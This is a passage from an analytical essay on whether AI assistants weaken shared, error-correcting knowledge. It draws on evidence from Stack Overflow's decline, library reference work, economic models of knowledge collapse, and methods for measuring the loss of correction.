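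Two bloggers, Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky, opened Stack Overflow in 2008 as a free alternative to a site that charged programmers to read answers. Users vote on, comment on and edit the answers, which anyone can read. A better answer can overtake an earlier one, and a comment can warn that the code no longer works in a newer version of a program. Later visitors see the correction next to the mistake.

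### The first six months of ChatGPT

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, made an early estimate of ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow. They used difference-in-differences to compare the site's weekly posts (questions and answers) with those on four sites whose users had less to gain from ChatGPT. Two were programming sites, one in Russian and one in Chinese, because ChatGPT wasn't officially available in Russia or China. The other two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at then.

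Over the six months after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow's posts fell by an average of 15% relative to the other sites. (The 2023 version of the paper, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, reported about 16%.) The fall grew as more people took up ChatGPT, reaching about 25% by the end of April 2023. Questions alone fell by an average of 10%, but that estimate is less certain. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* reports a larger fall in questions, averaging 14% and reaching 28% by May 2023.

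The 25% is probably an underestimate, since some users of the comparison sites must have turned to ChatGPT too. The comparison doesn't hold much beyond mid-2023, because good models have since become available in Russia and China and can now do mathematics. By contrast, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* rules out a fall of more than 3.4% in Reddit communities where people ask for information.

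The share of questions with more downvotes than upvotes stayed flat, so people were posting fewer good questions as well as fewer bad ones. Posts from people with 1 to 100 earlier posts fell by a little over a fifth, and posts from those with more than 100 fell by about 15%. Posts from first-time posters fell least, by 8%, although another study that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite found a sharp fall among new users.

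Experienced users reduced their answers more than their questions. That matters for catching errors because the people who answer are often the ones who notice that an older answer is wrong. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) reports 22% fewer answers after ChatGPT's release, and 26% fewer questions whose asker had accepted an answer. These are simple before-and-after counts, so they include any decline already under way.

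Later studies disagree about who is leaving. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study by Du, Li and colleagues of seven communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. On the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half, with little change among committed regulars. If both findings are right, Stack Overflow is losing its experts now, and some other Stack Exchange sites may run short of them later.

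### Routine questions and unfamiliar ones

Neha Sharma of the Wharton School and Simin Li of Tulane University argue that people took routine questions to AI but kept asking unfamiliar ones on Stack Overflow, a pattern they call "selective substitution". They analysed about 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Users tag each question with the tools it involves, and Sharma and Li counted a question as new if its tags had never appeared together before. In the months after ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or 10,669 a month, while questions with new tag combinations rose by 3.9%, or 1,672 a month.

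So the site lost more than six familiar questions for every unfamiliar one it gained. The measure of novelty is rough, since an easy question counts as new if it involves two tools that nobody has mentioned together. But *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured difficulty directly and found a similar shift. It used an AI system to classify 54,600 questions, mostly about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from an average of 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The share of basic questions fell most clearly on common topics, where a model has the most material to learn from.

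This is consistent with the finding that votes stayed stable. A beginner's question can be clear and useful, so questions could get harder without voters rating them better or worse. Most of the change in difficulty also came after the period del Rio-Chanona and colleagues studied.

Selective substitution describes the first few months well, but by the end of 2025 most of the advanced questions had gone too. Han and colleagues' conclusion that complex knowledge has persisted rests on percentages of a collapsing total. The site received about 109,000 questions in November 2022 and between 3,300 and 4,200 in December 2025. If the Python shares held for the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 a month to roughly 2,000, and basic ones from about 37,000 to fewer than 300.

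Better models are one likely reason. Another is that people have less incentive to post hard questions on a site that fewer experts read.

### How many questions are left

Published figures for Stack Overflow's monthly questions conflict, even though most come from the site's own public database. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) uses results from early August 2026. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), a German trade article, uses data up to 24 October.

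| Month | PPC Land | KIberblick |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,204 | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | not given | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,175 |
| September 2026 | not given | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions, so a month's count normally shrinks over time. That could explain why the later article's July figure is lower, but not why its figures for December 2025 and June 2026 are higher. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives a third number for December, 3,862. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) reported only about 300 a month in early January, probably because it counted a month that had just begun.

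These disagreements hardly affect the conclusion. The site now gets about 1,000 questions a month, less than 1% of what it got when ChatGPT came out. Users posted 808 in the first 24 days of October, so the decline may be levelling off, though moderators will delete some of those.

### The decline before ChatGPT

Stack Overflow's busiest month was March 2014, more than eight years before ChatGPT. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) dates the decline from that year, when moderators began closing more questions, and closing them faster. Newcomers often had their questions closed as duplicates of old ones that didn't quite match. In 2018 a company executive admitted that many people found the site hostile or elitist, according to the blog post *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*.

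But the early decline was slow. PPC Land reports that annual totals peaked in 2016 and stayed above two million until 2017. The blogger says the sustained fall began in March 2018.

By a rough calculation, this older trend accounts for between a quarter and a half of the questions lost since ChatGPT's release. Monthly questions fell by 47% between March 2014 and November 2022, or about 7% a year. At that rate, the site would still have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026, when it actually received 969. Annual totals fell faster between 2020 and 2022, by about 15% a year. That rate would have left about 58,000 questions, but it is probably too steep because the pandemic had raised the 2020 total.

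AI may not explain all the rest of the decline. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, points to a strike by the site's volunteer moderators in 2023 and to later changes in its policy on AI-written content. The strike was connected to AI because the company had told moderators to stop flagging such content, but a study of the strike attributes it to years of decisions made without consulting the community. Still, a dispute over moderation is unlikely to have kept more than 50,000 questions a month off the site three years later. The early comparison with other sites and the disappearance of easy questions on topics that models handle best also point to AI.

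### What programmers lose

Stack Overflow's owners say reports of its death are exaggerated. In a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company says developers are asking more advanced questions and visiting to verify AI answers. It cites its own survey of more than 30,000 people. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% visit less often for simple questions, while 16% visit more often to check the source of an AI answer.

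So AI does send some people to the site, although fewer than in the previous year's survey. The survey probably makes the site look more popular than it is. As Our World in Data points out, frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see the survey, so it tends to miss people who have left altogether.

Counts of new questions also don't measure how many people read the roughly 24 million old ones. Programmers can still use the archive to check claims about old tools, but it can't help much with a new tool that nobody has asked about. Old answers also go out of date unless visitors keep correcting them.

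Programmers can cope with this better than patients could, because they can test an answer by running the code. Many errors show up immediately, and a coding agent can find and fix them without asking anyone. But code can run as expected and still leave a website open to attack. On a question site, an expert might have warned about that in a comment, but a programmer who asked an assistant may never learn of the problem.

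Even when a programmer finds the mistake, the correction usually stays in her chat. KIberblick describes teams where five people ask their agents the same question and get five slightly different answers. Stack Overflow is testing a site where AI agents can share solutions and verify one another's, which could make such corrections public again. This verification will be more useful if the agents run the code instead of only reading it, since models tend to make the same mistakes.

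### What students and library directors report

Price (2026), in *New Journal Article*, presents a survey of 236 American university students by Lund, Teel and colleagues. The students still found information mainly through search engines, but AI had become increasingly important, especially for younger and international students. Students who used AI frequently were also more satisfied with its answers. Lund and colleagues describe AI as both a complement and a competitor to libraries.

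Both could be true, but a single survey can't show how often either happens, because it doesn't follow students as their habits change. The survey also asked about library resources such as databases, and a student who uses a chatbot instead of a database may never have spoken to a librarian.

Academic library directors expect AI to bring them some new work. Ithaka S+R's *US Library Survey 2025* polled 483 directors at four-year American colleges and universities in November and December 2025. Of these, 83% expected demand for teaching people how to use and judge AI to grow within three years, but only 31% said their staff did very or extremely well at helping students evaluate AI-generated content.

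Their staffing plans don't suggest that people have stopped asking questions. Over the next five years, 20% planned to add posts in frontline services and 19% expected to cut them. But these are directors' plans and opinions, and the directors could be wrong about what students want. The response rate was 36%, and the survey left out public libraries, where the man with the heart tablet is more likely to go.

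### What counts as a reference question

Yearly counts of questions from well before 2022 to well after it would be better evidence. Two American bodies, the Association of Research Libraries (ARL) and the Association of College and Research Libraries (ACRL), ask libraries for such figures. But under both bodies' 2024 definitions, a question counts only if library staff help to answer it. Spears (2025), in *Reference stats reporting of Chatbot transactions*, noticed that this excludes answers from a library's own chatbot and asked colleagues at other libraries whether anyone was reporting them anyway.

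Suppose a library answers 10,000 questions a year and then installs a chatbot that takes 3,000 of them. It will report 7,000, just as it would if those 3,000 questions had gone to ChatGPT. That figure is correct as a count of the questions a librarian checked, but badly wrong as a measure of how many readers have left the library. Comparisons between libraries will also be wrong if some include chatbot questions and others don't.

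The second gap is in the federal record. The US government surveyed academic libraries as part of its data collection on colleges until it retired that section after the 2024–25 academic year, according to ACRL's *2026 Top Trends in Academic Libraries* (2026). ChatGPT was released partway through 2022–23, so the survey covers only two full academic years after that. Small libraries outside the two associations relied on the survey to compare themselves with others, and researchers used it to study library funding.

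### Budget cuts as another explanation

The loss of funding data is a problem because budget cuts are the most obvious other reason for a fall in questions. ACRL reports that three-quarters of academic libraries have had their budgets cut since 2020, some by more than 10%. Funding was falling even before the pandemic, and spending per student at four-year institutions has dropped by 20%. ACRL blames falling enrolment and cuts to government grants, among other things. Shorter help desk hours and fewer students will both reduce the number of questions, with or without AI.

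In the Ithaka S+R survey, 81% of directors said lack of money was a main constraint on improving their libraries. Almost half had eliminated vacant posts in the previous three years. Among libraries that had cut posts or hours, half had made cuts in frontline services, where readers are most likely to ask for help.

Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing libraries that cut their desk hours with similar ones that didn't. If questions per student fell by 30% in the first group and 10% in the second, the shorter hours would account for about 20 percentage points of the larger fall. The shared 10% fall could come from AI or from an older trend.

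The comparison works only if the cuts had an outside cause, such as a state budget crisis. If a university shortened library hours because students had already stopped coming, the comparison would make a loss that AI caused look like an effect of the budget. This could well happen, since 77% of directors regularly show usage figures to their supervisors, and those figures may influence the next budget.

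The cuts to library budgets are well documented. It is plausible that libraries are also losing questions to AI, but nobody has measured it. Such a loss would probably do less harm to shared error-checking than the collapse of Stack Overflow, because libraries do most of their checking before anyone asks a question.

### Looking for books that don't exist

AI also creates some questions for librarians. A chatbot recommends a book or article with a real author and a believable title, and a reader asks the library for it. The librarian searches the catalogue and other databases, finds nothing, and has to work out whether the reference contains a small mistake or the chatbot made it up.

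For *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, Jinio and Lastimosa collected 19 comments from library workers on Reddit in April 2026. They found that reference work was becoming "verification and repair", with staff spending a lot of time checking plausible but wrong information, and concluded that AI is changing librarians' work rather than replacing it. That may be right, but comments from 19 people who chose to answer a question about AI can't show it. Library workers with a good story about an invented book are more likely to reply than those whose readers have stopped coming, because the latter have less to describe.

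Looking up the work is enough to expose an invented reference, as with the invented cases that lawyers cited in court. But the correction usually reaches only the reader who asked. Other people who receive the same reference have to discover this themselves, unless a library publishes a list of invented references or the AI company finds out.

These requests also complicate the statistics. If a library lost 1,000 ordinary questions a year to AI and gained 1,000 about works that AI had invented, its total would stay the same. To detect the change, staff would have to record what each question was about and whether the reader had asked an assistant first.

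## Can individually sensible use of AI run down shared knowledge?

Each programmer who asks an AI assistant instead of posting on Stack Overflow makes a sensible choice, but together they leave fewer public answers for later programmers, and the community ends up knowing less.

If one person's sensible use of AI runs down knowledge that others rely on, economists call the harm an externality, an effect of a decision on people other than the one who made it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this mathematically. In the model, very accurate AI advice can help everyone at first and still leave people who come later worse off, and shared knowledge can even disappear. The model is pure theory, so it shows what could happen under its assumptions but not how likely that is.

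### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

In the model, a good decision requires two correct judgements. One is about general knowledge that a whole community shares, such as how a disease works. The other is about the person's own case, such as a patient's symptoms. A judgement is correct if it falls within one unit of the truth. General knowledge may have some value alone, but facts about a case are useless without it, just as a list of symptoms is useless to someone who knows no medicine.

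Leaving out a constant, a person's expected benefit is

U = ΔG × G(X) + ΔX × G(X) × G(Y) − e^α / α.

X is the precision of general knowledge, and Y is the precision of what she knows about her own case. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so a higher number means a better estimate. The function G turns precision into the probability of being correct, which is 68% at a precision of 1 and 95% at 4. ΔG is the value of getting only the general judgement right, ΔX is the extra value of getting both right, and the two add up to 1. Her effort to learn is e, and α, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply the burden of effort rises.

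Her knowledge of her own case comes from three sources, whose precisions add up:

Y = 1/σ² + λ_I × e + τ_A.

σ² is how much cases vary, so 1/σ² is the precision she starts with. λ_I is how much a unit of effort teaches her about her case, and τ_A is the accuracy of the AI's advice.

The same effort also teaches the community a little. A doctor who works through a puzzling case mainly helps that patient, but she may notice something that holds for other patients too, as the pharmacist with the antacid did. General knowledge passes from one period to the next, and from one group of people to the next, as follows:

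1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + λ_G × I × eₜ) + Σ².

Here t numbers the periods, λ_G is how much a unit of effort adds to general knowledge, and I is the size of the community that pools what its members learn. Σ² measures how much the world changes between periods. If it were zero, X could never fall. The model therefore applies to fields where knowledge goes out of date, such as medicines or tax rules, but hardly to arithmetic.

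Each person's own contribution to X is negligible, so she ignores it. She increases her effort until a little more would cost her as much as she gained:

ΔX × G(X) × λ_I × g(Y) = e^(α − 1).

The function g is the slope of G, the gain in probability from slightly more precision. It shrinks as Y grows, so better AI advice makes effort less worthwhile. A fall in general knowledge does too, because a person can do less with facts she can't interpret. AI advice therefore reduces shared knowledge, and that loss discourages effort further.

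### The tipping point

Whether shared knowledge collapses depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this response with an elasticity, ε = 1/(α − 1). If the reward for effort falls by 1%, effort falls by about ε%.

When general knowledge (X) is small, the effort needed to stop it shrinking is proportional to X², while the effort people make is proportional to X^(ε/2), where ε is the elasticity. Knowledge therefore recovers from a further fall if ε is below 4 and keeps shrinking if ε is above 4. For example, if knowledge halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter of what it was. With an elasticity of 2, people's effort only halves, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 5, their effort falls to about 18% of what it was, which is too little, so knowledge shrinks again.

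Above that line, there can be a tipping point. A community that starts with more general knowledge than the tipping point settles at a high level, while one that starts with less drifts towards zero. As AI becomes more accurate, the high level falls and the tipping point rises until the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, general knowledge collapses in every community, however much it starts with.

This example uses made-up numbers in these equations. The elasticity is 5 (α = 1.2), with ΔX = 1, ΔG = 0, λ_I = 2, λ_G = 1, I = 100, 1/σ² = 0.5 and Σ² = 0.25. The community starts with plenty of general knowledge, and the table shows how much it ends up with.

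| AI accuracy (τ_A) | General judgement correct | Own case correct | Both correct | Benefit after cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 92% | 59% | 55% | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 86% | 64% | 56% | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 69% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3.5 | falls towards 0% | 95% | falls towards 0% | falls towards 0 |

With an AI accuracy of 0.5, the community is stable only if its general judgement starts out correct more than about 26% of the time. Above an accuracy of roughly 0.57, collapse is inevitable.

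At an accuracy of 3.5, the AI helps a lot at first. People still have the old stock of knowledge, so they get both judgements right 88% of the time instead of 55%. But they almost stop learning, and after six periods the figure is 52%, lower than before the AI arrived. After ten periods it is 43%, and after a hundred it is 15%. Periods in the model have no specified length, so the results can't be used to predict how quickly this decline would happen.

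With an elasticity of 2 (α = 1.5) and the other numbers unchanged, the same AI doesn't cause a collapse. General judgement falls from 94% correct to 54% and stays there. People still end up worse off, because they get both judgements right 51% of the time, compared with 63% without AI.

### Why more accuracy can do harm

More accurate advice benefits people directly, but each improvement helps less as the advice approaches perfection. Meanwhile, the harm from the decline in shared knowledge grows, because the less a community knows, the more it suffers from losing a little more. At some point the harm exceeds the benefit. Acemoglu and colleagues prove, under a mild condition on 1/σ², that welfare has a single peak as accuracy varies. The peak is at an accuracy of about 0.3 in the illustration, but with other numbers it can be at zero, in which case the community would be better off in the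 long run without AI advice.

Better pooling (a larger I) has no such drawback. Each person's effort adds more to the shared stock, and the richer stock gives people more reason to make an effort. If the community in the illustration pooled knowledge among 1,000 people instead of 100, collapse would become inevitable at an accuracy of about 1.09 instead of 0.57. Before that point, people who made no effort could get their own case right up to 79% of the time, instead of 70%.

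But the benefit of adding people diminishes quickly. In very large communities, the AI accuracy at which collapse becomes inevitable rises only with the logarithm of the community's size. The community in the illustration would need to pool knowledge among about 4 million people to withstand the AI with an accuracy of 3.5.

### AI trained on beliefs it has shaped

In that model, the AI advises people on their own cases but doesn't provide general knowledge. Real assistants also summarise what people in general believe, and companies train new versions partly on text by people who have read earlier versions' answers. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this loop.

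Everyone in the model starts with one noisy estimate of the same unknown number. People then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people they listen to, without getting any new evidence. They eventually agree, but usually on an answer that gives some people too much influence. The best answer is the plain average of all the first estimates, and the learning gap is the distance between that average and the answer people agree on.

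The AI's answer, a, changes according to

a(t + 1) = ρ × a(t) + (1 − ρ) × m(t),

where m(t) is a weighted average of people's current beliefs, with weights that represent the training data. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is how much of its previous answer the AI keeps, so a low ρ means fast updating. Each person takes part of her next belief from the AI and the rest from other people.

Suppose a majority group is twice the size of a minority, and links within a group are five times as likely as links between groups. The majority should have 67% of the influence on the final answer, but without AI it has 76%, because people mostly listen to their own group. If everyone then takes half of each new belief from a fast-updating AI (ρ = 0.1), the majority's influence rises to 79% when 80% of the AI's training data comes from the majority, but falls to almost exactly 67% when 62% does. So even a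 fast-updating AI can reduce this imbalance if its designers know the community well.

Acemoglu and colleagues look for a mix of training data that improves learning across a whole range of communities, which differ in how segregated they are and how much each group relies on the AI. Practically no mix does this if the AI updates faster than a certain speed, but a range of mixes does if it updates more slowly. A fast-updating AI passes the distortions in today's conversation straight back to the people having it, while a slow one averages over a longer history.

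This is a weak argument against frequent updates in practice. Fast updates have no benefit in this model because the truth never changes and nobody discovers anything. In practice they can be useful. A pharmacist, for example, would want her assistant to know about a safety warning issued that morning.

Correcting for the majority's influence is also difficult. When the majority is twice the size of the minority, drawing more than 80% of the training data from the majority always makes learning worse, and the harm grows as the groups become more segregated. If everyone relies on the AI only a little, giving the minority most of the weight helps at moderate levels of segregation. It overcorrects when the groups mix freely and also makes learning worse when they hardly talk to each other.

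The same paper compares one global AI with several local sources in a hypothetical case with two topics, such as local health and local jobs, where a different group has first-hand information about each. A local source could be a newspaper, a professional body or a specialised AI. Each local source learns only from the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. In this case, local sources improve learning on both topics. Replacing them with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic, because the AI uses the same mix of training data for both. Giving more weight to the group that knows about health means giving less to the group that knows about jobs.

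That result assumes a cruder AI than today's assistants. An assistant that consults cardiologists' guidelines for questions about hearts and statutes for questions about leases behaves more like a collection of local sources, even if one company runs it. The result applies better to an assistant that answers from a general impression of what people write. Acemoglu and colleagues leave mixtures of global and local systems to future work, along with competition between several global ones. Competition might help less than it seems to, because leading models often make the same mistakes.

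### How much depends on the assumptions

The knowledge-collapse model attracted a lot of attention on social media, partly because Daron Acemoglu had shared a Nobel prize in 2024 for earlier work on institutions. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object to posts claiming that AI is mathematically guaranteed to destroy human knowledge. In the model, collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which the paper doesn't measure.

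An elasticity above 4 would be a very strong response, with a 10% fall in the reward for studying leading people to study about a third less. Doctors and lawyers have to train for years regardless of what an assistant can do, and they risk their licences if they stop keeping up. Contributors to Stack Overflow have no such obligation, and new questions there have almost vanished. But some of the same reasoning may continue in private chats and company documents, so that decline doesn't show how much less people are learning.

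A low elasticity is only partly reassuring, because the condition applies to the tipping point alone. In this model, AI advice erodes shared knowledge at any elasticity, and shared knowledge approaches zero as the advice approaches perfection, even when the elasticity is below 4.

Kallel and El Louadi also describe the AI's advice getting worse as shared knowledge declines, because the AI draws on that knowledge too. This is plausible, but the original equations don't include it. In them, the quality of the AI's advice (τ_A) stays fixed, and people end up with accurate facts they can't use. If the advice did get worse, people would have more reason to learn for themselves, which could slow or stop the decline.

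*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) simulates something like this. People in a changing world can learn about it themselves, with effort, or more easily copy an AI that reflects what the population knows. Copying becomes less useful as more people do it, so some go back to learning. The population ends up understanding the world exactly as well as it would have without AI. In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025), a similar population does better when it has several AI systems trained on different groups and a procedure for choosing among them.

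When shared knowledge is poor, learning for oneself becomes more attractive in the simulation but less attractive in the collapse model. Each seems realistic in some cases. A company that finds nobody understands a new machine has a good reason to study it, but a patient who can't make sense of any of her test results may give up trying. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026), the outcome likewise depends on how strong people's incentive is to do a task without AI, and on how badly AI deteriorates when it trains on its own output.

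Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects instead that each period in the collapse model has one group of identical people, who learn only to make their own decisions. Real populations include older experts who spend much of their time passing on knowledge and correcting other people's. Robbins compares them with grandmothers, who many anthropologists think helped human groups survive by providing for children after their own childbearing years. These experts would keep adding to general knowledge even if everyone else stopped, so it could never fall to zero.

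This is a serious omission, and adding universities, regulators and medical journals would have a similar effect. But experts start as beginners, and beginners who let an assistant do the work may never gain expertise. Robbins calls the grandmother's contribution a demographic fact, but people don't become experts just by getting older.

### AI that adds to public knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar assume at first that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the model's weakest assumption and point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose protein structure predictions are now available to every biologist.

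Mathematics is an even clearer exception. The original paper mentions a 2022 AI search for faster ways to multiply matrices. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI released an AI-generated proof in November 2026 of how quickly the number of steps must grow with the size of the matrices. Any mathematician can use that result, and the program Lean can check such proofs step by step.

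Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to let AI add to general knowledge, using a term, τ_syn, for the precision it contributes in each period. General knowledge then can't fall to zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the Stone Center, the MIT centre that published the paper, says public knowledge will still erode unless AI's contribution is very strong.

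Erosion of general knowledge needn't leave people worse off, though. Before AI, people in the illustration added about 9.5 units of precision to general knowledge in each period. If the highly accurate AI adds 0.2, about a fiftieth as much, after people have practically stopped learning, general judgement settles at 63% correct, down from 92%. But since people get their own case right 95% of the time, they get both right 60% of the time, compared with 55% before AI. A small group of Robbins's experts who contributed the same 0.2 would have the same effect. These figures depend on made-up numbers, but they show that a modest source of new knowledge can prevent a collapse and leave people better off than before AI.

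AI could also help people share what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of an assistant that helps a clinician turn a difficult case into a published report, so the same effort teaches the community more. In another extension in the original paper, pooling improves as AI becomes more accurate. With an elasticity of 5, shared knowledge would still vanish as accuracy keeps rising unless each extra unit of accuracy enlarged the pool about twelvefold.

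The mathematics of 2026 therefore changes the result for mathematics, where anyone can check a proof and old theorems stay true. It changes the result much less for drug safety. Reasoning alone can't reveal that an antacid is making patients' heart tablets less effective, because somebody has to observe the patients and report it.

People also need to be able to judge what AI contributes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a model in which AI that creates knowledge pushes human experts towards the unexplored edges of their fields. It also warns that as people become less able to verify AI's work, they rely more on AI to monitor itself. False claims could then enter the shared stock along with true ones, and the equations above would count both as knowledge.

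### Capping accuracy or pooling knowledge

The most controversial policy in the original paper is a cap on how accurate AI advice may be. A regulator would add random noise to the advice so that people still had a reason to learn. If shared knowledge had already fallen below the tipping point, the regulator would first suspend AI advice until that knowledge recovered, then allow advice up to the accuracy that makes people best off in the long run.

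Capping the AI's accuracy means deliberately giving some people worse advice. In the illustration, the AI could help people get their own case right 95% of the time, and the best cap would limit them to 64%. A patient who took the wrong dose because of the added noise would be right to complain, even if future doctors knew more as a result.

The paper also leaves out losses during the transition, because it judges each policy by average welfare over an infinite future, which no finite period can affect. By this measure, the harm from a 50-year suspension would not count, nor would the benefit of the first few periods of highly accurate AI, when people in the illustration decide better than ever before. A regulator who gave any extra weight to people alive now might well choose a looser cap, or none.

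A cap would also be hard to enforce. Kallel and El Louadi point out that no company wants to make its own product worse, that accuracy is hard to define in law, and that governments couldn't easily check one another's compliance. They think rules for particular professions, or warnings like those on medicine packets, would be more realistic. Robbins objects that a cap restricts a useful technology when the real need is for people whose job is to maintain knowledge. Robbins proposes senior posts in medicine, law, engineering and education for experts who check and correct what AI produces.

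*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) proposes regulating the errors in AI content instead of its accuracy on personal questions. In their model, errors spread from AI through a social network and return to the AI as training data. The errors die out only if the loop as a whole multiplies them by a factor of less than one, and Bos and Bosi calculate how much AI content a regulator would have to filter to achieve that. Filtering can be done without anyone giving bad advice, but only if someone can recognise the errors.

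Pooling knowledge has the broadest support because it helps however accurate the AI is. The Stone Center's examples include public forums, professional networks and open repositories. An assistant could contribute by asking the man with the heart tablet for permission to send an anonymous report to the drug regulator. The regulator's staff would need time to investigate the extra reports.

In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer doubts that markets will pay to maintain shared knowledge. Companies can sell a prediction about one customer, but they earn little from replicating a result or checking a public claim. Fetzer wants universities, public agencies and civic groups to maintain shared knowledge that outsiders can audit, and expects resistance from the United States, whose economy and influence depend heavily on businesses that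 profit from private information. That may overstate how united American interests are.

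## How a loss of error-correcting capacity could be measured

Economic models can show how shared knowledge might shrink, but whether it does has to be measured. It is easiest to count the people who have stopped asking pharmacists, librarians and reporters, but a loss of users isn't the same as a loss of correction. A pharmacist who loses a tenth of her customers may still hear about every common error from the rest. A newspaper that keeps all its readers will correct fewer mistakes if it stops paying the editor who handled complaints.

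The diversion ratio describes the loss of users. To measure the loss of correction, researchers have to follow errors instead of people.

### Asking people what they would have done

When two companies want to merge, competition regulators estimate diversion ratios to find out whether the companies are taking customers from each other. Economists define a diversion ratio as the share of customers who switch to a particular rival, out of all those who stop buying a product when its price rises. Few customers leave over a small price rise, so a survey may not find enough of them. As Conlon and Mortimer (2021) explain in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, Britain's competition regulator therefore asks shoppers where they would go if their store closed.

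A small price rise drives away only customers who hardly cared which product they bought, while a closure affects every customer, so the two can give quite different estimates of what customers do instead. Using car sales data, Conlon and Mortimer found that the estimated share of buyers who would buy no car was around 30% lower when based on second choices than when based on a small price rise.

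Someone who stops using an assistant may ask nobody instead, just as someone who decides against one car may buy no car at all. If a company began charging for its assistant, the people who left might mostly have idle questions that they would never take to a pharmacist. A survey of all users would probably find more people who would ask a pharmacist instead. Both results could be correct, but the survey comes closer to measuring how many questions pharmacists have lost to the assistant overall.

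People are also poor judges of what they would have done. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a rash at midnight may sincerely say she would otherwise have seen a doctor, even though the rash would have cleared up before she got an appointment. Saying so also sounds responsible, so surveys may overstate how often assistants replace professionals. Asking people about one specific question on the day they put it to the assistant should reduce the problem but won't remove it.

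### Staggered launches

Comparisons based on staggered launches, as in studies of ride-hailing, don't depend on anyone's memory, but they fail if the groups would have diverged anyway. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested how much unrelated divergence would undermine their estimate of Wikipedia's losses. The estimate held if the divergence after AI Overviews launched was no more than 40% of the largest pre-launch change in the German comparison, or 35% in the French one. That margin isn't very wide. The average effect also probably understates the effect on people who saw an overview.

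Comparisons are riskier when people choose when to start using an assistant. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), households that took up ChatGPT made more conventional searches at first, but by weeks 20 to 30 their searches had fallen by about 39% of the level before adoption. Using earlier data, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues found in *Beyond Search* (2026) that people visited more websites after adopting a chatbot. These findings don't strictly conflict, since people can search less and still visit more sites, but both could partly reflect why people adopt. For example, someone who starts a law degree may begin using ChatGPT and visit dozens of new websites in the same week, both because of the degree.

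### Taking the assistant away

A randomised experiment avoids that problem, because people are chosen at random to lose the service. Agarwal and Sen ran one on AI Overviews, but they had to recruit people whose browsing they could record. Participants used Chrome on a desktop computer as their only browser and had visited at least 25 different websites in the previous 20 days. The results may not apply to someone who asks one health question a month on a phone.

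An experiment on a few hundred people is also too small to affect the rest of society. Showing 374 people more links to a newspaper, for example, would not lead it to rehire an editor. Two weeks may be too short even for participants' habits to change, since Padilla and colleagues saw little change in people's searching until about 20 weeks after those people adopted a chatbot.

An outage cuts off all of an AI assistant's users at once. *Beyond Code* (2025) argues that a sudden loss of access gives better evidence than gradual adoption, because users don't choose when it happens. Researchers have used ChatGPT outages this way. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used them to study how relying on AI-written solutions affected students' learning, and He (2026), in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, counted 21 full outages during US stock-trading hours in 2023 and 2024.

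Researchers should have plenty of outages to study. According to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, the number of days with serious disruption across four major AI apps rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. But if services fail because demand is unusually high, outage days aren't typical. Users of one assistant can also switch to another, so an outage at one company doesn't show what people would do without any assistant.

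The most detailed study of an outage covers the roughly six hours on 4 October 2021 when Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp all failed. *User Behavior in Digital Markets* (Valet, 2026) reports how 11,864 Americans and 2,420 people in Spain spent that time on their devices. It uses a diversion ratio in minutes. If people spend 20 fewer minutes on Facebook and 10 more on YouTube, the ratio is 0.5.

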